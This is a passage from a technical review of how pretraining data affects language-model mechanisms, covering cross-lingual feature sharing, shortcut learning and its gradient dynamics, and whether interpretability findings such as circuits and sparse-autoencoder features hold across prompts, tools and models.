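Hu and colleagues also trained a model on a language in which every string is followed by an exact copy of itself. This improved the model's grammar judgements in English but did not help it predict English text, which they attribute partly to the copy language's lack of nested structure. Training on highly repetitive data therefore does not always help a model predict other text, although Hu and colleagues did not check whether this model had formed induction heads.

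### Sharing between languages

Induction heads can work in any language because they don't depend on what the words mean. Facts and grammar are harder to share. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) found that models with stronger multilingual abilities tend to share a larger proportion of their neurons between languages. This is only a correlation, and the models also differ in design and training data. Several groups have tried to isolate the effect of the data by training their own models.

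When Harrasse and colleagues raised the share of English in the training data from 20% to 90%, the overlap between the features of other languages and those of English increased from 77% to 84%. But a shared space formed in the middle layers with every mixture, so they attribute the sharing partly to the architecture and partly to the data. They also turned off the features for one language in the late layers and turned on those for another, which made the corresponding word in the second language much more likely, though often not the top prediction. This experiment is better evidence of reuse than the overlap is, because it suggests that the middle layers supply the same content to both languages.

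Including paired translations in the training data made little difference to sharing between languages in Leino and Tiedemann (2026), *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*. The researchers trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 80% English and 20% Finnish. Paired translations made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the data. Every model drew 5% of its text from the translation datasets, so the subject matter stayed similar as the share of paired text changed.

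In all four models, the proportion of neurons that barely distinguished the languages peaked in the middle layers, at nearly 60%. The models with paired translations had 3 to 8% fewer neurons that distinguished the languages moderately well, but no consistent reduction in the most language-specific ones. With one model per condition, differences this small could be due to chance. The measure is also a weak test of reuse, since a neuron that responded at random would count as shared.

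Leino and Tiedemann also changed the models' output language directly by adding a single direction to the activations in each layer. All four models then continued English stories in fluent Finnish, and training on more paired translations did not make the Finnish more fluent. The models could apparently separate language from content without being shown which sentences meant the same thing.

The order in which a model learns languages may matter more. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, trained models on one of 15 first languages and introduced English at different points. The overlap between languages in the neurons for English grammar depended on how similar the first language's syntax was to English syntax, and this relationship was stronger when English came later. But the models that started English later also trained on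 less of it, so the study cannot separate the effect of order from the effect of quantity.

### Shared tokens and shared facts

In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of shared tokens by training 24 models, each on English and one other language. For each pair, they controlled which tokens the two languages shared. They then used only English examples to teach the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives accuracy in the second language, where guessing would score about 33%.

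| Second language | All natural overlap | Only tokens with similar meanings | Only tokens with different meanings | No shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75% | 74% | 75% | 43% |
| German | 69% | 70% | 69% | 35% |
| Turkish | 49% | 56% | 52% | 38% |
| Chinese | 63% | 60% | 56% | 36% |
| Arabic | 61% | 61% | 49% | 33% |
| Swahili | 48% | 49% | 43% | 34% |

Accuracy in English hardly changed, so the models had learned the task, but without shared tokens they mostly could not apply it in another language. This supports part of the argument that different tokens lead to separate processing. Kallini and colleagues measured transfer and the similarity of representations, not circuits, so their results do not show that the languages used different neurons. Transfer could also fail in a shared component if the two languages represented its inputs differently.

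In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied why a model stores a fact once or separately for each language. They trained models with about 2 million parameters on made-up facts, such as where a person was born, in two artificial languages. The languages had different sentence templates but used the same names, cities and years. The models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

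To measure how far a model had unified the two languages, the researchers averaged the following ratio over facts:

sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X).

X and Y are a fact's representations in the two languages, and sim is their average cosine similarity. The score's correlation with accuracy across languages was 0.97 when the representations were activations and 0.94 when they were gradients. The gradient result suggests that models which transfer facts also update similar weights for both languages, but the score does not identify the neurons involved.

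Two properties of the data kept facts separate. The first was how well the language predicted the answer, as when Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often. Blum and colleagues added the same new facts to two copies of a dataset. In one copy, the added facts made each answer equally common in both languages, and in the other they made the existing differences larger. Transfer was worse in the second copy. The second property was how easily the model could identify the language. Writing one language in capital letters reduced transfer, even though the facts and sentences were the same.

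Using ten times as many facts or training for ten times as long did not improve transfer, but using more sentence templates improved it substantially when individual tokens did not reveal the language. As in the experiments on learning from examples, diversity of expression mattered more than quantity or repetition.

Translating more of the facts also improved transfer, which seems to conflict with the small effect of translations on English and Finnish. Ordinary web text may already contain many of the same facts in both languages, so adding translations would change little. The English and Finnish experiment also did not test recall of facts learned in only one language.

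Blum and colleagues argue that facts become separated by language early in training, when a model can reduce its errors by predicting a likely birth city from the language alone. Once the model has learned where each person was born, it can answer without the language, but the language still strongly influences its representations.

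## How training data leads a model to rely on shortcuts

In experiments by Blum and colleagues, a model guesses a person's birth city from the language of the text. The language is a shortcut, because the guess works only as long as language predicts city. Developers want the model to use the person's name, which is the intended feature.

### Predictivity and availability

How much a network relies on a feature depends on the feature's predictivity and availability, which Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues varied separately in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023). Predictivity is the share of training examples in which the feature alone gives the right label. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from its input.

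The researchers embedded two features in lists of 100 numbers and trained networks to sort the lists into two classes. The intended feature predicted the correct class 90% of the time. Multiplying the other feature, the shortcut, by a larger constant made it more available. When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough constant, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Some reliance on a shortcut can be optimal, so the researchers subtracted the best possible classifier's reliance from each network's. The excess grew with network depth and was much smaller in networks without a nonlinear activation function.

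For very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, Hermann and colleagues derived that the output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ. Here a is the constant that multiplies the feature, and μ is half the distance between the averages of the two classes, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The less accurate feature should therefore have more influence once its constant is more than 1.24 times as large as the other's. The derivation uses several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias, not its size.

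The same thing happened with photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird had a predictivity of 99%, but as the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell far more than it would for an optimal classifier. Making the bird larger, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy.

### A background cue that is right 95% of the time

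Suppose a training set has 1,000 bird photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 950 of them. A model that classifies birds only by the background scores 95% on new photographs with the same mixture. It scores 50% if the backgrounds are random, and 5% if they match the bird only 5% of the time. A test set from the same source as the training data would show only the 95% score.

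The cue's worth during training is the amount by which it can lower the loss. With no information, the best a model can do is give each label a probability of one half, for an average loss of 0.69 nats. If the background matches in a share q of the photographs, the best prediction from the background alone has a loss of

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

The table shows what happens when the developer adds counterexamples, such as waterbirds on land.

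| Counterexamples added | Share with matching background | Loss removed by the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.49 nats |
| 100 | 86% | 0.29 nats |
| 300 | 73% | 0.11 nats |
| 900 | 50% | 0 |

The first 100 counterexamples enlarge the training set by only a tenth but make the background cue about 40% less useful. The 40% figure assumes that the model is not yet using the bird to predict the label. If the bird always determines the label, a model that has fully learned to recognise birds gains no information from the background. Yet training often produces a model that still uses the background, which needs explaining.

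### Why the intended feature stops improving

With the usual loss for classification, the strength of an example's gradient is proportional to its error, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Before training, the error is about 0.5 on every photograph. Once the network has learned the background cue, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on matching photographs and 0.05 on counterexamples, so the errors are 0.05 and 0.95. The average error is

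0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095,

which is 19% of its original value. The gradient that would teach the network about birds shrinks by the same factor, and half of what remains comes from the 50 counterexamples.

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) gives the general formula for the factor as 4q(1 − q). The derivation assumes that one part of the network has learned the best prediction from the cue and that the rest still contributes almost nothing. Adding 100 counterexamples raises the factor from 0.19 to 0.47, and adding 300 raises it to 0.79. If the background matched in 99% of photographs, the factor would be 0.04. If it always matched, the gradient for the bird would disappear as the network became certain.

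Researchers call this gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates it with two classes of points on a plane. When a straight line could not separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden neurons used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the points slightly, so that a line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal one. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this. Penalising large outputs did, because it stopped the network from reducing its loss by using one feature to produce larger and larger outputs.

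A smaller gradient slows learning but does not have to end it. Qiu and colleagues found that small networks with an unlimited supply of new examples eventually learned the intended feature even when the cue was right 99% of the time. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a task where the label depends on whether two inputs differ, and a third input is the cue. They proved that if counterexamples are rare enough, a network trained for about as long as it would need to learn the task without the cue gets nearly all matching examples right and nearly all counterexamples wrong. This is compatible with Qiu and colleagues' finding because it concerns a limited training run rather than the eventual outcome. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified calculation for a single neuron suggests that the intended feature would overtake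 the cue later if the share of counterexamples stayed fixed.

Because real training sets are finite, a network can also memorise the examples where a shortcut fails. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always gave the right label. Another, the shortcut cue, was ten times as large and gave the right label 90% of the time. The rest were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on new examples where the cue was right only 10% of the time. It labelled about 90% of new examples correctly when the cue was right and about 30% when the cue was wrong. It had used the noise, rather than the input that was always right, to fit the training examples where the cue was wrong.

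This seems to contradict the finding that linear networks have little shortcut bias, but Hermann and colleagues' lists contained no noise that a model could use to memorise exceptions. It also suggests that repeating 50 counterexamples many times would help less than collecting new ones, although both change the proportions equally. The loss function also contributes to shortcut reliance, which Puli and colleagues reduced in image and language tasks by changing the function so that it no longer rewards unlimited confidence.

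### How language models learn to compare countries

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, provide the most detailed evidence about shortcuts in language-model pretraining. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but France appears about three times as often in the training corpus of OLMo-2, a family of open models. A model that picks the more familiar name would wrongly answer France. Still, this shortcut often works because larger countries tend to be mentioned more, with a correlation of 0.62 between area and number of mentions on logarithmic scales.

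The researchers saved each model many times during training and fitted a logistic regression to its answers at each point. The regression had three inputs:

- how often each country had appeared in the training text so far;
- which country the question named first;
- the true areas.

They then removed one input at a time from the regression. If it became much worse at predicting the model's answers, the model's behaviour depended on that input. They asked every question in both orders so that a preference for a position could not be mistaken for a preference for a particular country.

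The model's answers followed frequency first, then position, and finally the true values. Position is strictly a shortcut only if the order of the names predicts the answer in the training text; otherwise, following it is a habit that does not help.

To test whether the data cause these phases, Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters for two passes over about a billion tokens of web text. In some runs, they replaced a small part of the text with sentences that state the correct comparison. They ran each condition with three random seeds.

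| Share of comparison sentences | Frequency phase | Position phase | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Peaks at step 200 | Lasts to the end | Never |
| 0.01% | Peaks at step 200 | Lasts to the end | Never |
| 0.1% | Peaks at step 200 | Short | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Peaks at step 200 | None | Within 1,000 steps |

Only the amount of relevant data differed, and at most 1% of the text changed, so this is strong evidence that the data determined whether these models got past the position phase. The models had not just memorised the pairs, because when the researchers left a fifth of the country pairs out of the comparison sentences, the true areas became about as important for those pairs as for the others. But the same countries still appeared in other pairs, so a model could have learned to rank them from the comparisons without learning any areas.

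The amount of comparison data had no effect on the frequency phase, so the researchers changed the frequencies. In ordinary text, a few countries account for most country mentions. When the researchers selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when they also balanced the comparison sentences. The correct comparison also appeared earliest and most strongly when both were balanced. For a task about people's birth years, the balance of the comparison sentences mattered more, perhaps because ordinary text mentions people much less often than countries.

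This second experiment is less well controlled because balancing the mentions also changed the subject matter. It meant choosing different documents, for example fewer about American politics and more about small countries. Balance also did not fully explain the frequency bias, which never vanished in models trained on ordinary frequencies. Even late in training, these models were more accurate when the right answer was the more common name.

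### The same phases in larger models

Chan and colleagues then examined saved versions of OLMo-2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They had not added comparison sentences to these models' training data. On country area, all four models relied first on frequency and then on position. The two smaller models never began to use the true areas. The 13-billion-parameter model did so after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. At the end of this phase of pretraining, accuracy was 61%, 65%, 74% and 85%, from the smallest model to the largest.

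Leaving the frequency phase can make a model less accurate. The smallest model answered 67% of the questions correctly after 5 billion tokens, but only 44% after 693 billion. The largest model also relied heavily on the order of the names for a time. When asked after 84 billion tokens which of two people was born more recently, it picked whichever name came second, in both orders, for 72.5% of the pairs.

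The researchers extended the test to nine comparisons, such as the box-office takings of films and the endowments of universities, and asked for both the larger and the smaller item. After 9 billion tokens, frequency was the most important input in 15 of the 18 variants for the largest model. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more common name is usually wrong, so partial learning of the task would not explain the result. Some tasks skipped a phase, but the phases mostly occurred in the same order. The researchers also repeated the first 1,000 training steps of the smallest model to examine it before its first public checkpoint, and frequency already dominated seven of the nine tasks at step 200.

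Results from the large models support the order of the phases but not the claim about their cause, because nobody varied those models' training data, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. All four model sizes trained on largely the same corpus, but only two learned to compare areas. So the amount of relevant data a model needs probably depends on its size.

### Answers that follow the form of a sentence

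Language models can also learn shortcuts from grammar. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 statements linking pairs such as Paris and France. Each type of fact, such as a country or a genre, had its own sentence template with a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The wording was neutral, so only the grammar indicated the type of fact. The table gives the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model.

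| Wording | Usual template | Template from another domain |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

The antonyms reverse the meaning of the sentence but hardly affect the answer. That alone could be because the model completes a familiar pair of names regardless of the sentence's meaning. The drop in the right-hand column is better evidence of a shortcut, since the names and the neutral meaning stay the same and only the grammar changes. Larger models were no less affected. In the paper's most striking example, a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but the fine-tuned models' low scores on random words show that such answers were not typical of them.

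In this experiment the template predicted the type of fact perfectly, which rarely happens in natural text. Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested released models without further training. When OLMo-2 7B classified the sentiment of short messages, its accuracy with synonyms fell from 85% to 48% when the prompt used another domain's template. Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy did not drop with synonyms, but it fell from 67% to 22% with antonyms. These results are weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment, because accuracy may have dropped simply because a template from another task is a confusing instruction.

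Some benchmarks contain shortcuts. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that models can solve much of MNLI, a popular test of this ability, from surface properties of the second sentence, even after words that a human reader would need are removed. On ANLI, whose creators tried to exclude such cues, every system performed close to chance once the nouns were removed. The paper concludes that a high score on MNLI does not require understanding the sentences, but not that models fail to understand them.

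### Shortcuts from pretraining without labels

Unlike the bird example, most pretraining uses no labels. A network can learn a feature that helps with the pretraining task, then rely on it in a later task where it is misleading. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found such features in image models trained without labels. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in 1904 but was responding to its trainer's unconscious signals. The paper warns that many later models can inherit the same flaw, for example when hospitals build several diagnostic tools on one pretrained network.

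*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) compared transformers trained on ImageNet with and without labels, and found that the training method significantly affected how much they relied on features outside the object itself.

Later training can reduce inherited shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images on 124 misleading patterns, and even the best models of the time often failed. Fine-tuning on artificial counterexamples helped with patterns that the models had not seen, but it lowered their overall performance, possibly because shortcuts give the right answer on most ordinary images.

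### Is a shortcut a separate module?

If a shortcut had its own neurons, developers could disable them and leave the intended feature alone. Shortcuts do appear to have their own neurons in some small networks. Qiu and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden neurons on lists of ones and minus ones, in which some positions determined the label and others formed a simpler cue that was right 90% of the time. By the end of training, some neurons had their largest weights on the cue and others on the positions that determined the label. The cue neurons persisted after the network had learned the intended feature, and faded only when the cue was a weak predictor, right about 60% of the time.

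This separation explains why a common repair works, in which developers freeze the network and retrain only its last layer on data where the cue is no longer predictive. Qiu and colleagues found that this mainly reduced the output weights of the cue neurons relative to the others. But the cue and the intended feature occupied different input positions, which makes separate neurons easier to form, whereas in photographs both come from the same pixels. For image networks, the researchers retrained the last layer once for each feature and found that few neurons had large weights both times. This suggests separation, but the test did not disable neurons and measure the effect.

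This kind of modularity seems to require counterexamples. In simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar, networks formed separate groups of neurons for the cue and the intended feature only when counterexamples were common enough. The group for the intended feature grew as counterexamples became more common. When there were too few, the intended feature stayed suppressed, so there was little to separate.

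Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found that no single block of layers accounted for a shortcut in larger image networks. They divided each of four kinds of network into six blocks, then trained some blocks on images with a shortcut, such as a digit in the corner that nearly always matched the class, and the others on clean images. Earlier and middle blocks mostly encoded the cue, while most of the loss of the intended feature occurred in the last layer. Training only that layer on clean images avoided 67 to 88% of the extra errors when the shortcut was common.

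So the intended feature was still largely usable just before the output. But a module can span many layers, and the experiment did not test whether the cue and the intended feature used different neurons within a layer.

How neurons divide between the cue and the intended feature depends on the learning rate as well as the data. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) compared two networks trained on coloured digits with different learning rates. The share of neurons that responded more to the digit's class than to its colour was 55.4% in one and 85.9% in the other. These figures measure selectivity, which is not enough to establish modularity. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) does not provide evidence of modularity either, because its theory assumes that shortcut neurons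 are separate.

### Whether correlated data cause both mixing and shortcuts

Shortcuts and mixed neurons both seem to come from correlated data, but the theory of Dorrell and colleagues suggests that a network can rely on a shortcut without having mixed neurons. In the bird example, all four combinations of bird and background occur, so a network that had to report both would be most efficient with separate neurons, however strong the correlation. But the background cue would reduce the loss by 0.49 nats, so training would favor learning it first. Consistent with this, the networks of Qiu and colleagues relied on a cue even though they had separate neurons for it.

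Missing or very rare combinations are a more likely common cause. If waterbirds never appeared on land and landbirds never appeared on water, the network could learn only the background, or one neuron could respond to both bird and background. Dorrell and colleagues' experiment with a 1% corner also suggests that a network can ignore rare combinations and mix its variables if mistakes on those combinations add little to the training loss. Béna and Goodman found less specialisation under strong correlation alone, but their measure might not distinguish correlation from mixing.

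No published study appears to have measured shortcut reliance and modularity together in a language model. Chan and colleagues analysed answers rather than neurons, and did not determine whether the position phase depends on induction heads. Qiu and colleagues came closest to measuring both, but they used tiny networks and did not demonstrate a double dissociation.

A direct test would be to train copies of one small language model on texts in which a cue agrees with the answer 50%, 95% or 100% of the time, with the same number of distinct examples in each condition. Researchers would reverse the cue to measure how much each model relies on it, then use the method of Saha and colleagues to look for separate neurons and subspaces. If the models trained at 95% agreement relied heavily on the cue but it remained separable, disabling its neurons or directions could repair them. At 100%, doing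 the same might remove the model's only way of answering.

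## Whether interpretability findings hold for models trained on other data

Most interpretability findings so far come from a small number of models. Researchers would like to apply them to other models, which were usually trained on different data. That data partly determines whether the findings still hold. A finding can also depend on the text researchers used to study the original model, and this dependence is easy to mistake for an effect of training.

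### Three datasets behind one finding

An interpretability result can involve three datasets:

- the model's training data, which shaped its weights;
- the tool's training data, if the researchers used a tool that has to learn, such as a sparse autoencoder;
- the probing data, meaning the inputs on which the researchers measured activations or tried ablations.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a post on the Alignment Forum, examines how a small Qwen chat model represents refusal. Qwen's developers chose the model's training data. The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on The Pile, a large public text collection, and another on a million conversations with chatbots. They then gave the model harmful and harmless instructions. If an autoencoder has no clear feature for refusal, the reason could be the model's training data, the autoencoder's training data, or the instructions used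 in the test.

Attribution patching doesn't require training a separate tool, so the only data that matter are the model's training data and the prompts. When researchers instead train a simple classifier on a model's activations, the labelled examples used to train it also matter.

A fair test of how a model's training data affects interpretability findings varies that data and keeps the other datasets fixed. Harrasse and colleagues did this when they varied the share of English in their models' training data. They trained every feature-extracting tool on activations sampled evenly from the five languages and scored the features on another balanced sample. They also balanced the text used to train the tokenizer. Differences between their models should therefore come mostly from the models' own training data.

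Suppose researchers find neurons in model A that support both code and mathematics, and someone concludes that model B has such neurons too. The conclusion needs four assumptions:

1. The neurons behave on other text as they did on the probing data.
2. A tool with different training text, or a different random seed, would have reported the same thing about model A.
3. Another model with A's design and data, but different random starting weights, would also have such neurons.
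4. B's training data contain whatever produced these neurons in A, and differences in design or training procedure don't matter.

Only the last assumption concerns B's training data. If the result is an artifact of the prompts or the tool, it may not even describe model A correctly.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

The best-known failure of this kind involves BERT, an early transformer from Google that fills in missing words. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues labelled its neurons by looking at the sentences that activated them most. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to song titles in one collection of text, to historical events with dates in another, and to something else in a third. Across four collections, neurons had an average of 2.5 apparent meanings each. The model stayed the same, so the differences must have come from the text.

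The paper gives two reasons: the way BERT arranges sentences in its activation space, and the narrow slice of possible English sentences that each common text collection covers. A neuron may respond to something broad, but its strongest examples can only show the kinds of text in the collection. Shone and Dunlap found a "John" neuron that could easily mislead people this way. Someone who probed it with text about computer security might label it a hacking neuron, while someone who used religious text might label it a Gospel neuron.

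Directions had the same problem as single neurons, although some kept the same meaning in all four collections. Changing the text can therefore help identify which labels to trust.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote a particular next token are less vulnerable to the illusion, because their effect should be more consistent across contexts. For each neuron it studied, the strongest examples came from at least two of the smaller datasets that make up The Pile. Two datasets is weak evidence of consistency, and the paper accepts that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. But the argument fits the "John" neuron, which adds the same name in both contexts.

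The same concern applies to recent claims that most neurons in language models are easy to interpret. In November 2026, testingthewaters raised it because interpretability is meant to explain and predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Besides gibberish and malicious prompts, testingthewaters suggests testing "glitch" tokens, which make models behave strangely, and system prompts and other documents that developers especially emphasise in later training.

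The post also proposes judging an explanation by whether it tells you more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt would. Tigges and colleagues reported 95% accuracy, but that does not settle the question, because their passages still came from a particular collection.

### One task, several circuits

Circuits also depend on the probing data. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Each variant kept its task's basic rule but changed the prompt's complexity, grammar or subject matter. The researchers then found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others.

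They measured how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour with a faithfulness score:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here m is the preference for the correct answer over an alternative, measured with only the circuit intact (C), with the whole model intact (G), and with everything ablated (∅). A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. A transfer failed if the borrowed circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise. The table counts pairs of variants across GPT-2 and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

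| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person who receives something | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which item is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In 93 of the 136 pairs of variants, the circuit failed to transfer in at least one direction. Counting each direction separately, 172 of 272 transfers succeeded. A one-way transfer could mean that one variant's mechanism contains the other's. Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list scored 0.93 on that variant and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item.

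The overlap between two circuits poorly predicted whether they would transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for the few pairs that did not transfer at all.

High faithfulness does not prove that a task has a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues combined addition problems with questions about boxes and searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as that of the circuits found for each task alone. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the search had apparently joined two mechanisms. Of the combined circuit's connections, 28% belonged to both original circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the box circuit. The researchers suggest sorting examples into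 groups by their attribution scores, then finding a circuit for each group.

Whether a model appears to use one mechanism or several for addition can depend on how similar the mechanisms must be to count as the same. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight. For each group, he ranked the more than 79,000 connections in Gemma 2 2B by the effect of ablating them, then compared the rankings. When he required a rank correlation of 0.6 to put groups in the same family, he found about five families, such as problems with equal numbers of digits and problems with a longer first number. At 0.4, he found a single family, which suggests that all the problems rely on some of the same components.

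The split was also visible in the model's answers. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum.

If one team found an addition circuit in model A using short numbers, and another found a different circuit in model B using long ones, the difference would be weak evidence about the effect of training. Both teams would need to use the same problems, preferably of several kinds.

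### What a sparse autoencoder brings with it

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another and counted the pair as shared if the two had very similar directions. Only 42% of features were shared for Pythia 160M, and 30% for a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in no other.

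Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret. One autoencoder had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the closest feature in another autoencoder was unrelated. So if an autoencoder has no feature for a concept, that is only weak evidence that the model does not represent the concept.

The text used to train the autoencoder also matters. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features and trained on 400 million tokens of activations from the same model. The table shows the share of activation variance that each reconstructed.

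| Autoencoder's training text | Tested on chat text | Tested on The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

These differences were moderate, but the difference for refusal was large. The researchers had already calculated a direction for refusal from the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. One feature from the chat autoencoder reconstructed that direction better than 32 features from the autoencoder trained on The Pile. The researchers suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in The Pile for an autoencoder to learn a feature for them.

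The study also trained autoencoders on the base model, the version before its training as a chatbot. An autoencoder trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with The Pile. For reconstructing this direction, the autoencoder's training data mattered more than whether the model had learned to chat. The study used one small model and one autoencoder per combination of model version and dataset, so part of the difference between individual features could come from the random seed.

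An auditor who compared two models using autoencoders trained on different text might find differences that come from the autoencoders rather than the models. But an autoencoder's training text does not need to match the model's exactly. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on text that models had generated from scratch, then measured how many features recurred when only the random seed changed. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% recurred with the model's own text, compared with 13 to 22% with three sets of instructions and answers, a type of text unfamiliar to this model. For Pythia 1.4B, two of the three instruction sets gave almost the same result as the model's own text. For five other models, slightly more features recurred with at least one ordinary web collection than with the model's own text.

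The amount of text used to train a sparse autoencoder also matters, though its effect depends on the measure. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared smaller training runs with a run on 500 million tokens. Autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens often reconstructed activations nearly as well as those from the full run. But in one type of autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched those of the full run, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens.

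Training the autoencoder on randomly sampled activations gave better reconstructions, but training it on samples chosen for diversity gave features that another language model could describe more accurately in 79% of comparisons. So an autoencoder whose features have convincing labels does not necessarily reproduce the model's activations best.

More data cannot make autoencoders agree if there is no single best set of features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that autoencoders agree given enough data if several conditions hold, including that all the best solutions contain the same features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) shows how this condition can fail, using a simulation with 100 known features, of which 80 varied independently and 20 shared a two-dimensional subspace. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but each of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of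 the time. The shared subspace was more reproducible than the features within it.

Prieto and colleagues found a circle of months, which places twelve features in a plane. Two autoencoders could divide the circle differently even if both found the plane. In that case, comparing the plane across models would be more informative than looking for a matching "June" feature.

### Five ways for a mechanism to be the same

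Even with identical prompts and tools, researchers have to decide what would count as finding the same mechanism in another model. Trott distinguishes five kinds of correspondence:

- **Function:** the components do the same job.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Position:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Relation:** they interact with other components in the same way, as when an induction head depends on a previous-token head.
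- **Configuration:** they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations.

Trott treats function as the minimum requirement and the other criteria as additional evidence. Two circuits can do the same job even if they are in different layers, and sharing a layer doesn't mean that two heads do the same job. In most transformers, the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

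He tested two of these correspondences, development and position, on previous-token heads. For each attention head h and sentence of n tokens, he calculated the average attention from each token to the one before it:

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A_h(i, i − 1),

where the sum runs from the second token to the last, and A_h(i, j) is the share of attention that the head gives to token j when processing token i. The sentences came from ten English stories. Trott applied this measure to nine random seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training.

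In all the models, the highest score rose sharply around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. The average correlation between training curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and to a greater degree. The position of the heads varied much more. In the smallest models, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

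This is good evidence that the timing does not depend much on the seed. However, the saved versions nearest to step 1,000 were hundreds of steps away, so small differences would be hard to see. Trott also measured only where the heads attend and did not ablate them, so the result does not establish that they have the same function.

These models were all trained on the same dataset, so the test cannot show whether the timing would be the same with different data. They also processed the same number of tokens per step. Their common timing could therefore partly reflect a shared training setup, as Aoyama and colleagues' results on induction heads would suggest.

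### Changing the model's training data

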